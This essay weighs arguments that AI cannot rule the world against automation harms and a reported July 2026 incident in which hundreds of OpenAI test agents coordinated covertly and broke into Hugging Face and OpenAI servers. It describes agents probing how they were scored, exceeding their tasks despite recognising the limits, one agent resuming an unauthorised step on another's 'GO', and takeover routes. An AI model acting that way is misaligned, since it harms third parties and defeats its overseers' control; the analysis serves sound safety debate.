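### Why Landgrebe and Smith are not afraid

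In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, Landgrebe and Smith quote Elon Musk's warning that AI could become an immortal dictator. They reply, "Relax. Machines will not rule the world."

One of Landgrebe and Smith's reasons concerns the *Singularity*, a supposed point after which machines keep designing more intelligent machines and nobody can stop or control the process. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the first of these machines would need people's help, so it would have to persuade them to take part in a series of very complex projects. Only an AGI could do that, and they think AGI is impossible. But the staff of AI companies don't need persuading, because they already want to build better machines. Anthropic's engineers, for example, leave most of their coding to Claude. This isn't a Singularity, but it shows that a machine can get help without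 being persuasive.

Their other reason is that a takeover requires something that wants power, and that an algorithm can't want anything. *Where this is no will there is no way* (Thomson 2023), an interview about the book, attributes chatbots' achievements to the will of the people who build and use them. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) dismiss as hyperbole the idea that evil, hyperintelligent systems will "switch off" mankind.

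These arguments are about takeover. To get from there to having no fear of AI at all, someone would need a broader argument:

1. No AI will ever have human-level general intelligence.
2. Only an AI with human-level general intelligence could cause a catastrophe.
3. So no AI will ever cause a catastrophe.

The second premise, which people who argue this way often leave unstated, is doubtful. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which had no general intelligence, spread between computers and locked people's files, forcing British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the will behind the worm was human because criminals wrote it, so harm that nobody intended is a better test of the premise.

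### The degeneration effect

Fjelland replies to the book in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*. He accepts that AGI is impossible but asks whether ruling the world requires it. Judging by the politicians of the past decade, he suspects that it doesn't. He is worried about what technology does to people, not about a robot revolt. His particular concern is the *degeneration effect*, the tendency of skills to decay when people stop practising them.

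He takes an example from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*. In February 2009 a passenger plane was approaching Buffalo on autopilot when a signal warned that it was losing lift. The autopilot switched itself off, as designed, and the captain took over. He pulled the lever back when he should have pushed it forward to lower the nose and gain speed. The plane slowed further and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board.

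In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its GPS antenna came out of position. The equipment kept giving positions, but they were wrong, and for thirty hours nobody noticed that the ship was off course. One officer failed to spot an important buoy, but he trusted the equipment so much that he didn't report this. The ship ran onto a sandbank, though nobody was hurt.

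An autopilot and a GPS receiver are about as narrow as machines get, so these cases count against the second premise. They are weaker evidence of lost skill, because pilots also made fatal mistakes before autopilots existed. Automation can also prevent more accidents than it causes:

$$\text{risk per flight} = P(\text{pilot faces an emergency}) \times P(\text{pilot mishandles it})$$

Suppose that without an autopilot, pilots face an emergency on one flight in 1,000 and mishandle 1% of them, which causes one accident in 100,000 flights. If an autopilot cuts emergencies to one flight in 10,000, but pilots who are out of practice mishandle 5% of them, the accident rate falls to one in 200,000. If they mishandle 20%, it rises to one in 50,000. The degeneration effect therefore makes flying more dangerous only if the share of emergencies that pilots mishandle rises by a larger factor than the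 number of emergencies falls.

Fjelland thinks something similar is happening to reading and writing. He is more concerned about readers who look up fragments without the background to judge them, and then think they know something, than about the columnist's son who refused to memorise the American presidents on the grounds that everybody has a smartphone, which he doesn't mind. People also learn by writing, because they have to work through the facts to put them in their own words, and a student who leaves the writing to a chatbot misses that learning.

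Fjelland also worries that many of the people who run technology companies believe technological progress is inevitable. If they act on that belief, he says, computers could in a sense rule the world without being intelligent. He recommends that Landgrebe and Smith change their book's title and delete the subtitle and the last page, where they predict that new occupations will replace those that machines take over.

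Most of this harm would be gradual. It could become a catastrophe if millions of people lost the same skill and then the system they all relied on failed.

### Denning's networks of agents

Denning thinks the limits of machines are part of what makes them dangerous. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence that falls short of ours but can still cause severe problems. He considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. People leave much of what they want unsaid, and Denning thinks machines can't infer it. It may therefore be impossible to *align* machines reliably, or get them to do what people intend.

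Suppose a warehouse manager tells an AI agent to stop late deliveries, and it cancels every order that might arrive late. She never ruled this out, because no employee would need to be told not to do it. The supplier's agent might then respond by halting production before anyone at either firm notices.

This argument has the same weakness as Denning's case against AGI, since language models have learned a lot that people never state. Many models could probably explain why the manager would be angry, but a system that can describe what people want may still do something else.

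### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what went wrong. OpenAI also let three outside investigators examine the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, and they published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

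OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

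Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. Agents later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customers' data. It called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training.

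The incident supports Denning's prediction about networks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The incident gives less support to his explanation, because at least some of the agents recognised the limit that mattered and ignored it. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, then joined in. One stopped because it judged the step unauthorised, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part.

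Landgrebe and Smith could say that none of this required a will. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly objects to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy, and thinks the real danger is inadequate safeguards. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even if all of them are right, the agents broke into the servers and no person had told them to, so a system can do this kind of harm whether or not it wants anything.

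The hundreds of AI agents that broke into a technology company did not need human-level generality to do it. Landgrebe and Smith claim in their book that no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of even a crow. If they are right, the agents broke in with less general intelligence than a crow has. General intelligence is evidently a poor measure of how much damage a system can do.

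But an agent breaking into software, like one writing a program, can test each step immediately, so the incident is weak evidence of how well agents would run a port or a hospital. The agents in the incident also did some of the work badly, interfering with one another and spending days working from a false assumption about the scorer.

Ordinary precautions might have prevented the attack. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product could make its model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in this test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight. Wijk and colleagues' work was also limited, because they relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records and the later break-in at OpenAI was outside the scope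 of their work.

### Which dangers need more ability

The incident was a serious security breach, though far from a catastrophe. It shows that AI below human level can do serious harm on its own. But some of the worst outcomes probably require a more capable machine.

| Danger | What it requires | Does it need human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skills they still need | A reliable machine for one task | No |
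| Mass surveillance or propaganda | Narrow tools and people willing to misuse them | No |
| Agents break into computer systems unprompted | Skill with software, and weak safeguards | No, as July 2026 showed |
| Machines replace people in nearly all desk work | Human-level performance in nearly all those jobs | Yes, or very close to it |
| Machines take control from people and keep it | Long-term planning, and coping with people who resist | Disputed |

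Those who think a takeover needs at least human-level ability can point out that keeping power is harder than getting into a server. People would cut cables, change passwords and try things that no training data covered. The machines would also need electricity, spare parts and repairs for years, and much of that work would depend on people. The agents in July were far from being able to keep power. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that most of them stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons nobody knows, and that Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

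Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, disagrees. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes her as saying that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she has in mind, agents first take control of the AI company itself. Platformer adds that little is known about what the agents did once they had access to OpenAI's research computers. It quotes Dwarkesh Patel's point that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up hidden copies of themselves. But the evidence is also consistent with them not having done so, and the remaining steps to a takeover could be much harder than the first ones.

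Cotra's route to takeover does not obviously require AGI. A system far better than people at hacking, planning and deception might be able to follow it even if it were very bad at looking after a child. A proof that no machine can match people at everything would not rule out such a system. To rule out takeover, a sceptic would have to show that machines can't acquire some particular ability that takeover requires. The best candidate may be the ability to adapt for months to opponents who keep changing their methods, since current systems are weak at lasting learning. Many researchers are trying to fix that weakness.

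### The cost of being wrong

If governments and companies assume that human-level AI is impossible and it then arrives, they will have no tested way of controlling it and may not be able to undo the damage. Wrongly expecting it to arrive is harmful too. Landgrebe and Smith warn that much of the money spent on AI may be going "down the drain". A health service that expected AI to replace its doctors might train too few of them, and fear of a future takeover could distract people from the harms that Fjelland describes.

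A simple calculation shows how the two mistakes compare. Let $p$ be the probability that human-level AI arrives, $L$ the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, $r$ the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and $C$ the cost of preparing. Preparation is worth it on average if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies a probability of roughly 40% by 2050. At that probability, preparation that would prevent a tenth of the loss is worthwhile if the loss is more than 25 times the cost of preparing. For a sceptic who puts the probability at 1%, the loss would have to be more than 1,000 times the cost. The size of the loss is irrelevant only if the probability is zero, and the gaps in the impossibility arguments make a probability of zero hard to defend.

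The formula can also lead to too much caution. If $L$ is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any precaution, including one that stops researchers from developing useful medicines. Anyone who proposes a precaution therefore needs to show that it would reduce the danger, and to account for what people would lose because of it.

Some precautions are worth taking whether or not human-level AI ever arrives. Isolating and monitoring AI agents would have been worthwhile in July 2026, and pilots who regularly fly by hand are better prepared when an autopilot switches off. Halting AI development for a decade or training fewer doctors is much harder to justify without a view on how likely human-level AI is.
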